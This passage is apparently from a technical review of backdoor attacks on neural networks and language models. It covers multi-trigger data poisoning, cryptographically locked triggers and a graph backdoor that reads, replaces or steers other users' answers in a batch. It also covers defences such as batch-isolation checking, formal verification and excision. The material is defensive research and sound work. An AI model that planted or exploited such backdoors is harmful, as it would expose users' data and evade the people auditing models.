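Yang and colleagues explain the failures by the backdoor's two conditions: most defences look for a trigger alone, and the backdoor does not respond to a trigger alone. A press report, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, gives the same explanation. But this does not explain the failure of the three detectors, because the researchers attached the prompt before running them. One of the two conditions was already met, and Neural Cleanse only had to find a white square. A simpler explanation for the untargeted models is that the attack moves each class to the next one, so no single class has an unusually small trigger.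 It is unclear why inversion also missed the targeted models.

CLP did better than the researchers suggest. They count it as a failure because it lowered accuracy, but a clean ResNet18 adapted in the same way reaches only 54.10%. CLP stopped the attack and left accuracy about two points below that of the clean model. The accuracy lost was mostly the extra accuracy that the attacker's training had added.

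BadBone is a weight backdoor, so it is evidence about architectural backdoors only by analogy. The problem most likely to carry over is that a check a defender runs before adapting a model can miss a condition that arises afterwards. This would be equally true of a condition built into the graph. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

### Several triggers in one language model

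In an "any" design, the triggers must not interfere with one another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested this by poisoning three language models of 2 to 3 billion parameters with the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". Each name appeared in 150 mislabelled training examples. Training a model on all three triggers instead of one changed each trigger's attack success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the error rate on other inputs stayed at about 20%.

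Similar triggers strengthened one another. Adding triggers that the model represents similarly to "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar", raised the success rate of the word "James" alone from 42.73% to 70.90% on Llama. With 20 other words between "James" and "Bond", the attack still worked 86.43% of the time, compared with 43.72% for the model trained on one trigger. This makes the attack more robust, but it also gives a defender more fragments to find.

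The researchers' repair method removes all the triggers at once without identifying them. They compared the weights of clean and poisoned models and found the largest differences in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and in the MLP layers, which process each word's numbers separately. They reset these layers to the values they had before fine-tuning, then retrained them on clean data. The average attack success rate on Llama fell from 90.29% to 22.97%, close to the 22.56% they reached by retraining the whole model.

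The abstract describes the method as requiring "minimal parameter updates", but the best result involved retraining 78% of the parameters. The method also requires the model's original weights and a clean copy of the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the same problem in a model that contains eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three random words. The experiment removes one backdoor at a time and measures the effect on the rest. This matters to defenders because removing a known backdoor could in principle also weaken unknown ones that share weights with it. Separate architectural branches share no weights, however, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged.

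Very little of this evidence comes from architectural backdoors. Langford and colleagues did not test how to remove their interleaved backdoors. Their GoogLeNet backdoor, which responds to features common to three classes, comes close to an "all" design, but they tested only whether people and chatbots could spot it. None of the experiments described here put an "any", "all" or threshold backdoor into a computational graph and then tested inversion, component scoring or branch removal against it. The counts of branches and tries given earlier come from arithmetic and have not yet been tested against a real attack.

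### Triggers locked by cryptography

If an "all" design has enough conditions, nobody can find its trigger by guessing. Cryptography achieves the same effect with a mathematical proof. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid signature without the private key is computationally infeasible.

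*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor in any classifier. One part of the input serves as a message and another as its signature. A verification circuit runs beside the classifier and takes over the output if the signature is valid. A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. If signatures are unforgeable, no efficient algorithm with this "black-box" access can distinguish the model from a clean one.

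Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. They explain that a defender who collects triggered images cannot make new ones. The public key in the circuit doesn't help, because it can only check signatures, not create them.

The verification circuit is an architectural backdoor because it is separate from the classifier's weights. The proof that it is undetectable covers only defenders with black-box access. A defender who reads the graph can see a signature checker next to an image classifier. This is suspicious but doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since Ngo and colleagues propose the same arrangement for watermarking models and authenticating users. The defender also cannot activate the backdoor to see what it does.

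The researchers' claim that the attack is "impossible to prevent under the standard assumptions" is too strong. A defender with access to the graph can delete the circuit. Even a defender who never looks for the circuit could randomise the lowest bits of every incoming image, which would almost certainly invalidate the signature while barely changing the picture.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in a "white-box" setting, where the defender sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to a restricted class of networks that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Reading the graph does not help because it is the one the user asked for. Retraining with trustworthy random numbers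 would remove the backdoor.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends the white-box result to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. The attack adds random noise to some of the weights in the final, fully connected layers, together with a faint signal along a secret direction s. This direction is sparse, meaning that it involves only a few of a layer's d inputs. The proof compares the result with a clean model that has the noise but no signal. After subtracting the original weights and rescaling, a defender has to decide whether the remaining numbers come from

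$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta s s^{\top})$$

The distribution on the left is pure noise. The one on the right varies slightly more in the direction s, and θ measures how much more. Anyone who knows s can easily tell the two apart. Telling them apart without knowing s is a problem called Sparse PCA. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when s has at most about √d non-zero entries and θ is small enough.

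The theorem states that, if this belief is correct, any efficient detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider. It doesn't give the rate at which the advantage shrinks, so it does not limit the advantage at any particular width. The proof also assumes that the noise leaves the clean model's predictions unchanged. In tests, the model with noise agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

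The experiments suggest that the guarantee does not yet hold for some real networks. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 was 86.8% accurate and the backdoored version 78.3%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they were 94.3% and 85.2% accurate. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell these models apart with a test set, and the theorem is supposed to rule out efficient tests like this. The clean and backdoored versions of the vision transformer, a newer type of image model, were much harder to distinguish on CIFAR-10, at 97.5% and 97.3%.

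Three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The best of them reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings, although each setting had only ten pairs of models. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset was no more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on two of the three networks, while its success rate on ResNet-18 with SVHN fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

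Both white-box proofs are about backdoors hidden in a network's parameters, with the graph unchanged, so neither applies to a defender who looks for extra operators. Hiding an added circuit from someone who can read it would take a stronger tool, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code does not reveal how it works. Kalavasis and colleagues have used this tool in theory to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks, but according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical.

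## Leaks between users in a batch, and a formal check that finds them

The backdoors described so far change the answer to the request that contains the trigger. When a service processes several users' requests in one batch, a backdoor can also copy or change other users' answers.

Services process requests in batches to save time and money. To answer a prompt, a chip has to fetch a language model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip can then apply those weights to 16 prompts in little more time than one takes. The server therefore collects waiting requests into a batch, runs the computational graph once and sends each user their own part of the output. Batching is safe only if nothing in the graph carries data from one user's part to another's.

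### Reading, replacing and steering another user's answer

Küchler and colleagues built a backdoor that does carry data across. Their attacker changes the graph before the service loads it, then sends a request that begins with the trigger, such as "@@get". The detector looks for the trigger in the key cache, a store of numbers that the model keeps for the text it has read. The cache lasts until the answer is complete, so the backdoor stays active for every word the model writes. It can do three things:

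| Attack | What the backdoor does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Get | Copies the victim's output to the attacker's place in the batch | The attacker reads the victim's answer, which does not change |
| Set | Copies the attacker's output to the victim's place | The victim receives an answer the attacker chose |
| Steer | Shifts the model's internal values in a stored direction | The victim's answer changes in the way the attacker wants |

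Get and Set copy numbers exactly, so they work whenever the trigger fires. The researchers did not run experiments on them. Together they add 19 operators to Gemma-2B, which has more than 4,000, and about 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file.

Neither attack reveals the victim's prompt, because the model has already processed it by the time the detector fires. Steer can make the model repeat the prompt in its answer, which an attacker would presumably then read with Get.

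To test Steer, the researchers fine-tuned one or two layers of a model on 100 texts, each paired with the answer they wanted. They stored the resulting weight changes, which the backdoor applies only when the trigger is present. They tried this on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with seven choices of layer. The table shows the best result for each goal, with the unmodified model's rate in brackets.

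| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |
| Refuse, using the word "sorry" | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of layer. With one phrasing of the first goal, the success rate on Gemma ranged from 7%, no better than the unmodified model, to 88%. An attacker can try every layer in advance, so the highest success rates are a fair guide to the danger. These rates do not include the chance of sharing a batch with a particular person. The attacker cannot control that, so the attack is better suited to spying on strangers than on a chosen target.

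### The property to prove

A defender would like to rule out all such interference, whatever the trigger. Write a batch as X = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one item per user, and let Fᵢ(X) be the output for user i. The model keeps its users apart if, for every i and every pair of batches X and X′,

$$x_i = x'_i \;\Rightarrow\; F_i(X) = F_i(X')$$

If two batches contain the same item i, they produce the same output for item i, whatever the other items are. Computer scientists call this property non-interference. Get violates it because the attacker can send the same "@@get" prompt twice and receive different outputs, depending on what the victim asked. Set violates it because the victim's output changes when the attacker adds the trigger.

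Testing cannot establish that users in a batch are isolated from one another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, and a tester would have to try them in combination with other users' prompts. The Batch Isolation Checker, a program that Küchler and colleagues published with the attack, instead uses structural verification, which examines the model's graph to prove which data can reach which outputs.

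### How the checker works

The checker runs the graph on labels instead of data. For each tensor (block of numbers) in the graph, it creates a "shadow" tensor of the same shape, with one label for each number. Numbers from user 1 start with label 1, numbers from user 2 with label 2, and so on. The model's weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.

The labels then pass through the graph, and each operator has a rule for them:

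- An operator that changes each number separately, such as ReLU, leaves its label as it was.
- Addition gives each result the combined labels of the two numbers added.
- A matrix multiplication, a convolution or a maximum combines the labels of all the numbers that contribute to a result.
- An operator that only rearranges numbers, such as Reshape, rearranges their labels in the same way.
- Gather and Scatter, which read or write numbers at positions given by an index, need rules of their own, because the index may itself depend on a user's data.

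Suppose a tensor has two rows, one for each user, and the model multiplies it by a matrix of weights. Each value in row 1 of the result depends only on row 1 of the input and the weights, so it keeps label 1. If the model averaged the two rows instead, every value in the result would carry both labels.

A complete list of labels for every number would take too much memory in a large batch, so the checker stores only the lowest and the highest. A number from user 3 has the label (3, 3). Two labels combine as follows:

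$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = \big(\min(a, c),\, \max(b, d)\big)$$

Combining data from users 3 and 5 gives the label (3, 5). This label doesn't show whether user 4 also contributed, but two different numbers are enough to show that the data is mixed. Combining the neutral label, (+∞, −∞), with any other label leaves the other label unchanged. Each label can also mark a value as random. If an operator uses a random number as an index, for example, the checker has to treat the index as one that could point to any user's data.

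Finally, the checker accepts the model if every number in each user's output carries only that user's label.

In the Get attack, let the attacker be user 1 and the victim user 2. Just before the end, the backdoor selects one of the two users' outputs and writes it to the attacker's place in the batch. The result could come from either user, so its label is (1, 2) and the checker rejects the model. This works even if the trigger is unknown or never used. The checker also rejects the Set attack, where the backdoor overwrites the victim's output only if the trigger is present. The attacker's prompt determines whether that happens, so the victim's output depends on the attacker's data in either case.

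The proof does not require a search over inputs because each rule accounts for every value the data could take. If the labels going into an operator include every user who could have influenced the data, so do the labels coming out. Since the labels are correct at the input, they remain correct through to the output, and a single pass covers every batch of that shape. The proof does not depend on the values of the learned weights, which is encouraging for proofs about very large models.

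Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and 128 gibibytes of memory. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check. The 1,680 files they collected totaled about one terabyte. The average file was 0.6 gigabytes, which is roughly 300 million parameters at 16 bits each or 600 million at 8 bits. They did not measure how well the checker detects their own attacks, because the rules guarantee detection.

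### A scan of public models

The files came from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In May 2025, the researchers took all 519 repositories with permissive licences and kept the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model. The checker proved 361 of the 1,680 files free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269.

The other 1,050 files, or 62.5%, received neither result. Before running the check, the researchers had to confirm that the file was valid and that every operator had a rule, fix the size of every tensor, and identify which input dimension separated users. A file could drop out at any of these steps. Of the 630 files that received a result, 43% leaked, but the rate may be different for the rest.

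Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks to a standard operator called DynamicQuantizeLinear, which was working as specified. Childress and colleagues list the 269 models under compiler-based backdoors and blame "misuse" of the operator, but the original study does not report that anyone planted the leaks, through a compiler or otherwise.

Its purpose is quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. With 8 bits there are only 256 levels, so the operator needs a scale, the distance between one level and the next. The specification, ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, defines it as

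$$s = \frac{\max(0, \max x) - \min(0, \min x)}{255}$$

and takes the maximum and minimum over the whole tensor. If the tensor holds a batch, every user's numbers help to set the scale for everyone.

Suppose one user's numbers lie between 0 and 1, and one of them is 0.5. If that user is alone in the batch, the scale is 1/255, or about 0.004. Dividing 0.5 by the scale gives 127.5, which rounds to level 128 and converts back to about 0.502. If a second user joins the batch with a value of 100, the scale becomes 100/255, or about 0.39. Dividing 0.5 by this scale gives 1.275, which rounds to level 1 and converts back to about 0.39.

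The second user has changed the first user's number. Anyone who knew the level and saw the new number could work out the value that caused the change, since 100/255 × 255 = 100. A value above 255 would have rounded the first user's 0.5 down to zero. In a real network, users see only the final output, after many layers of such rounding, so the value is much harder to work out.

### Accidental and planted leaks

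*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that this accidental leak can reveal another user's text, at least in the laboratory, although Küchler and colleagues thought it might be difficult to exploit. The attacker shares a batch of two with the victim. As the model writes, it processes one token from each user at a time, and the victim's token slightly changes the probability that the model outputs for the attacker's. The attacker runs a copy of the model and tries candidate tokens in the victim's place, starting with the most likely, until the copy's probability matches the original to within a millionth.

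On three models of 1 to 135 million parameters, the attack recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens. It took an average of 985 and 1,343 guesses per token on the two general-purpose models, compared with about 25,000 when guessing in random order. The accuracy figures exclude attempts that ran for more than four hours. When the attack tried to recover news or encyclopaedia text from a model trained on children's stories, about nine in ten attempts exceeded that limit.

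An attacker could adapt the method to a larger batch by filling the other places with identical requests. In practice, noise is a bigger obstacle than batch size. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial service 20 times, the reported probabilities varied even at the setting that should make the output repeatable.

At the time of their survey, batch-wide scales were the default in one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in the dynamic quantisation tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak. Many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate, and it can be faster.

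Like quantisation, mixture-of-experts routing can accidentally cause leaks between users. It sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and in some designs tokens from different users compete for places in them. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker used this competition to steal prompts.

The checker rejects a model whether the leak is accidental or planted, so somebody has to find out which it is. An accidental leak through a batch-wide scale has no trigger. It affects every batch and leaks only a faint trace that takes thousands of guesses to decode, whereas Get delivers the whole answer in response to one request. A defender can also look for the first place in the graph where mixed labels appear, which is typically a quantisation operator if the leak is accidental and an operator that copies data from one user's place to another's if it is planted.

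An accidental leak can also hide a planted one. Once labels mix, they never separate, so all data that depends on the output of a batch-wide quantisation operator carries mixed labels, whether or not there is a backdoor further on. A defender who dismissed the alarm as a known quantisation problem could miss the backdoor. It would be safer to switch to separate scales and run the check again.

### Limits of the proof

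The checker cannot check a model that contains an operator it has no rule for, and new operators keep appearing. It also cannot handle models in which a tensor's shape depends on the data, such as when the graph keeps only the values above a threshold.

Each proof covers one combination of input sizes. A backdoor that activated only for prompts of a certain length could pass a check at another length, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every variant that a service will use. A service that accepts any length up to 2,048 tokens and any batch size up to 16 would need 32,768 checks, which would take almost two years on one server at 30 minutes each. Padding all prompts to a few standard lengths would make the number of checks manageable.

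The check can also raise false alarms. If a graph adds another user's number to a result and later subtracts it, the output does not depend on that user, but its label is still mixed. Küchler and colleagues write that a model is safe "if and only if" its output labels are as expected. Only the "if" holds in general, so a rejection is a reason to investigate but does not prove that data leaks.

The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, which is a reason to repeat the check after compilation. It further assumes that the server keeps users' data apart outside the graph. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke this second assumption by using a known vulnerability in vLLM to make the server reuse the first user's cached data for everyone. When two users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, both received a reply that greeted Alice. The model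 had not changed, so a check of its graph would have found nothing.

Shi and colleagues' defence, GIFT, works while the service is running. It records which user owns each region of GPU memory and blocks any operation that would mix different users' data before it starts. With models of up to 72 billion parameters, it reduced request throughput by at most about 5%. GIFT needs a rule for each type of operation, and Shi and colleagues still write these rules partly by hand. If an operation's source code is unavailable, they must infer its rule from samples of its behaviour, and the guarantee may no longer hold.

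The Batch Isolation Checker does not repair the models it rejects. A defender still has to find the operators responsible, remove them without damaging the model, and check the result.

The check also cannot detect a backdoor that acts within one user's request. The plate reader with the hidden sticker trigger would pass, because each driver's result depends only on that driver's photograph.

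## Formal repair of models with billions of parameters

To repair a model formally, the defender has to locate the malicious operators, remove them, and prove that the result meets a specification, a precise statement of what the model must do. Childress and colleagues write that formal repair "remains elusive" for graphs with billions of parameters.

How hard the proof is depends mostly on the specification. The owner of the plate reader could choose among three:

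- The model reads the plate correctly in every photograph in a stated set. Proving this is behavioural verification.
- Data reaches the output only by permitted routes. The batch checker proves a specification of this kind.
- The repaired graph computes the same function as a reference graph that the owner trusts.

A proof about routes would not help much with the sticker, because the sticker appears in the same photograph as the plate. The owner wants correct readings. Equivalence to a reference is only a substitute for that, but it is far easier to prove.

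### Checking every input at once

Consider a network with one input x, anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the model misbehaves if y exceeds 1.5, and the defender wants to prove that this never happens. Testing values of x one by one can't settle the matter, because there are infinitely many. But each ReLU neuron has only two states. It is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and returns 0. Once the defender fixes both states, the network reduces to a simple linear formula:

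| h₁ | h₂ | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | y = x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | y = −x | 1 |
| On | On | only 0 | y = 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | only 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds for every input. The verification programs Reluplex and its successor Marabou search through cases like these and rule out many without examining each one.

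A neuron is undecided if the stated inputs allow it to be either on or off. Here both neurons are undecided, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 cases. If x ranged only from 0.2 to 1, h₁ would always be on and h₂ always off, so one case would be enough. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten undecided neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second.

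Bound propagation avoids the cases by computing a range for each neuron and passing it forward. In its simplest form, it finds that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This takes little longer than running the network, but it doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The separate ranges leave out the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large for the same x.

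A slower version bounds each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number:

$$h_1 \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad y \le 1$$

The x cancels in the sum, and the proof succeeds. But the lines are not exact: at x = 0, the first one allows h₁ to be 0.5 when its true value is 0. In a deep network, such errors build up across layers until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Modern verifiers therefore start with bounds and split neurons into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

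Bound propagation might also help locate a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest using it to look for components whose outputs stay within fixed bounds whatever the weights are, though they did not test the idea. The method would flag a NAND gate made from a sign function, because its output always lies between 0 and 1, but it would also flag many harmless components, such as the softmax operator that turns scores into probabilities.

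### Which inputs to include

A behavioural proof covers only the inputs in its specification, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which inputs to include. Childress and colleagues describe the usual choice as every image almost identical to a known one, meaning that either no pixel changes by more than a small amount or the total change is small.

The usual proof covers only small changes to each pixel, typically up to about 3% of the brightness range. The checkerboard turns pixels black or white, which moves a mid-grey pixel by half the range, so a model could pass the proof with the backdoor intact. To cover the checkerboard, the defender could extend the proof to any colours in any 3 × 3 patch. A 32 × 32 image has 900 such patches, and each contains 27 free numbers (nine pixels in three colours). The extended proof would still not cover a 4 × 4 trigger.

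If the trigger is a digital signature, specifying the right set of inputs doesn't help either. The property being verified is false because valid signatures exist, so the verifier should return a counterexample. But finding one would require forging a signature, so the verifier would run out of time.

For a language model there is a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody can write down the correct answer to every prompt.

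### The limit of ten million parameters

In their survey, Childress and colleagues put the limit of current verifiers at roughly 10 million parameters in one place and at "tens of millions" in another. Neither figure is a hard limit. In 2022, competitors in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, solved some tasks in a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

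The easiest of those tasks vary only a single pixel, which leaves far fewer neurons undecided than varying the whole image would. Narrowing x to between 0.2 and 1 has the same effect in the two-neuron example. A small network with a wide set of inputs can be harder to verify than a large network with a narrow one, so parameter count alone is a poor way to state the limit of verification.

The survey's pessimism about large models is still reasonable for proofs about a model's behaviour, because a backdoor specification must cover a wide set of inputs and VGG-16 is less than a tenth of the size of a small modern language model.

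### Repairing the weights

Some repair methods also prove that the repair is correct. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur look for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network meet a specification.

Suppose the two-neuron network outputs y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, with both weights equal to 1, and the defender wants y to be at most 0.2 when x is 0.5. At that input h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so the requirement becomes 0.5v₁ ≤ 0.2. The smallest repair lowers v₁ from 1 to 0.4. For the limit to hold at every x from 0 to 1, the defender only has to check the two ends, because y = v₁x is a straight line in between. The check at x = 1 requires v₁ ≤ 0.2.

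Weights in earlier layers are harder to repair, because changing them can also switch later neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on, and the other computes the values. Changing one layer of the second copy then changes the output linearly, so a standard solver can find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that none exists.

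The result is no longer an ordinary network, since it needs both copies. A successor, *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), presents a method that changes only the parameters. Keeping the original structure is an advantage in most applications, but it also keeps any backdoor that is part of that structure.

The logic-gate backdoor sets every score on a triggered image to 0, whatever the weights are. The specification would require the correct class to score higher than the others, which would mean 0 > 0, so the solver would correctly report that no repair exists.

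With the checkerboard backdoor, the answer is less clear-cut, because trainable layers follow the point where the signal enters. Suppose that a single linear layer followed, and that the detector added the same amount a to every feature φⱼ. The score of class k would be

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}(\varphi_j + a) = \sum_j w_{kj}\varphi_j + a\sum_j w_{kj}$$

If each class's weights had the same sum, the trigger would raise all the scores equally and the ranking of the classes would not change. A weight repair could therefore cancel the attack in this simplified network, although the branch would remain in the graph and later training could undo the repair. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recognise this weakness in the attack and state that the path from input to output should contain no learnable parameters that could negate the trigger.

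### Cutting out the branch

Excision deletes the suspect operators and connections from the graph. For the logic-gate backdoor, the defender removes the multiplication by 1 − d*(x), leaving the ordinary network f(x). The original model returned f(x) wherever d*(x) was 0, which proves that excision preserves the output on every input that did not activate the branch. This proof needs no outside reference and works for a model of any size, but it doesn't rule out a second backdoor elsewhere.

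Removal is harder when the branch shares operators with the normal computation. In the checkerboard model, deleting the pooling layer would break the network, because the next layer requires the 6 × 6 grid that pooling produces. The defender has to keep the pooling and remove only the detector's signal.

A defender can leave a shared operator in place and replace the malicious value with one that has no effect. For an addition that value is 0, for a multiplication it is 1, and for a maximum it is a number lower than any other input can be. This works only if some value in the graph is purely malicious. On an interleaved path, one block of numbers may carry both the backdoor's signal and useful features, in which case no constant can replace it safely. The defender then has to rebuild that part of the network and retrain it.

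The weights may also have adapted to the branch. The backdoors of Langford and colleagues had no effect on the trained weights, so removing the branch would restore the clean model exactly. But if the weights had learned to cancel an imperfect detector's signal, they would still subtract it after the branch was removed, and the model would need some fine-tuning.

Childress and colleagues attribute to Bober-Irizar and colleagues an experiment in which excision cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 2%. The June 2022 preprint contains no such experiment, and its results don't fit these figures. Its VGG-11 with no backdoor misclassified more than a fifth of the triggered images, so if any wrong answer counts as a success, removing the branch could hardly have lowered the rate to 2%. The 2% figure is therefore not evidence that excision works on this design, though excision should work well.

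The survey also advises defenders to keep removing branches while the attack success rate stays high, for example around 40%. But they can measure that rate only for triggers they already know.

### Counting operators instead of weights

Excision and equivalence both concern the graph, which is much smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Gemma-2B has about two billion weights, or roughly half a million per operator. The Get and Set backdoors of Küchler and colleagues made up about 0.5% of its operators but little more than a millionth of the file. A defender who compares operators therefore has far less to search than one who compares files byte by byte.

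The number of operators grows mainly with the number of layers. Making a layer wider adds weights to its matrices, but a matrix multiplication is still one operator.

The batch checker keeps a label for every number in every tensor, so the computation it needs grows with both the size of the tensors and the number of operators. A proof method that treats a whole tensor as one object can avoid most of that computation.

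### Proving that two graphs are equivalent

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool of this second kind built to find accidental bugs. A large language model doesn't fit on one chip, so software splits its graph across many, and mistakes in the splitting can silently damage the results. Scalify tries to prove that the split graph computes the same function as the simpler single-chip version.

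Suppose a model multiplies the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4), which gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If two chips split the work, one computes 3, the other computes 8, and an operator called all-reduce adds them. One of Scalify's rules marks the 3 and the 8 as partial sums, and another treats all-reduce as the step that completes them. If the all-reduce is missing, the partial sums never match the 11 in the original graph and the proof fails.

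Scalify stores both graphs in an e-graph, a structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It applies rewrite rules that add equal forms without deleting the old ones. If the outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. To save time, Scalify works through the model layer by layer and reuses its results when a pair of layers has the same structure as an earlier pair.

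Zulkifli and colleagues ran it on an ordinary six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Layers | Time to verify | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 48 s | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1 min 40 s | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 2 min 37 s | 1.25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 1 min 52 s | 3.50 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 56 | 3 min 1 s | 3.23 |

From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the number of parameters rises about fiftyfold, the number of layers fourfold and the verification time just over threefold. Mixtral-8x22B took the longest to verify. It has far fewer parameters than Llama-3.1-405B but more complicated layers. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama-3.1-405B would fill 810 gigabytes, about fifty times the machine's memory. The proof doesn't use them, because it treats each weight matrix as a symbol that could have any value.

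An equivalence proof remains valid after retraining as long as the graph stays the same, while a behavioural proof must be redone after every change to the weights. However, an equivalence proof cannot detect a weight backdoor.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, reached a similar scale by another method. Their tool covers a full step of training, including the weight updates, and it checks the intermediate tensors as well as the outputs. For every tensor t in the original graph and every input x, it requires

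$$t(x) = \bigoplus_i t_i(x)$$

where the tᵢ are the pieces of t on different chips, and ⊕ stands for the way to put them back together, such as adding or joining them. TrainVerify turns both graphs into algebraic formulas and gives them to a solver. To keep the formulas manageable, it divides the graph into stages and proves the result on smaller tensors, with a further proof that it also holds at full size.

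Lu and colleagues used TrainVerify to verify training plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. They report that verification took up to half a day for the largest models, whereas Zulkifli and colleagues write that it takes days for the 405-billion-parameter model. Either duration is practical for a check that a company runs once before months of training.

Childress and colleagues write in their survey that "current verifiers cannot handle billion-parameter graphs". For equivalence, these two tools show otherwise.

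### What the proof takes on trust

Both tools assume that the original graph is correct. If someone had put the sticker backdoor in the single-chip version of the plate reader, Scalify would prove that the split version contained it too.

Scalify suits the defender well if the original graph is clean and the backdoor appears only in the second. It is sound, meaning that a successful proof guarantees equivalence as long as its rules are correct. It therefore could not prove that f(x)(1 − d*(x)) equals f(x), because the two differ on triggered inputs. It would also help locate the backdoor's branch. When a proof fails, Scalify reports each operator that it could not match despite matching all its inputs, along with the source line that produced it. These would include the first operator of a trigger detector that reads the raw image.

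This prediction is based on Scalify's design, because Zulkifli and colleagues tested it only on accidental bugs. Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. The two it missed arose outside the stage in which the compiler builds the graph. When an operator was missing, Scalify could identify the faulty function but not the missing operator.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that something is wrong, because Scalify may lack the rule needed to show that two correct graphs are equivalent. Its 25 general rules took about 6,500 lines of handwritten code, and a mistake in one of them could make it accept a bad graph. Scalify also relies on the compiler to record how the software split each tensor, so a malicious compiler could supply false records.

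Another gap is that TrainVerify ignores rounding. In the exact arithmetic it uses, (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ − x is always 0. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds 1 + 10⁸ to 10⁸, so for x = 1 it gets −1. An attacker could in principle use such an expression to activate a branch that is permanently off according to the proof. Exact arithmetic is sensible when looking for honest mistakes, because it avoids false alarms from harmless rounding differences. A defender against backdoors would need a separate check for expressions that are zero only in exact arithmetic.

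Lu and colleagues also leave out compilers, the low-level programs that run each operator, and the software that passes data between chips. A later compilation step can therefore undo what the proof established.

### Using a reference for repair

A defender who has a trusted reference graph can discard the suspect graph and load its weights into the reference, which is simpler than excision. If the backdoor branch never affected training, the result is the clean model. If accuracy falls, the weights had come to depend on the altered structure, and the model needs more training. Equivalence checking is then needed only to prove that later conversions preserve the reference.

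This works for models of any size, and it is probably the best repair available for a published design like Llama. A defender who also distrusts the weights can retrain from scratch, though few can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

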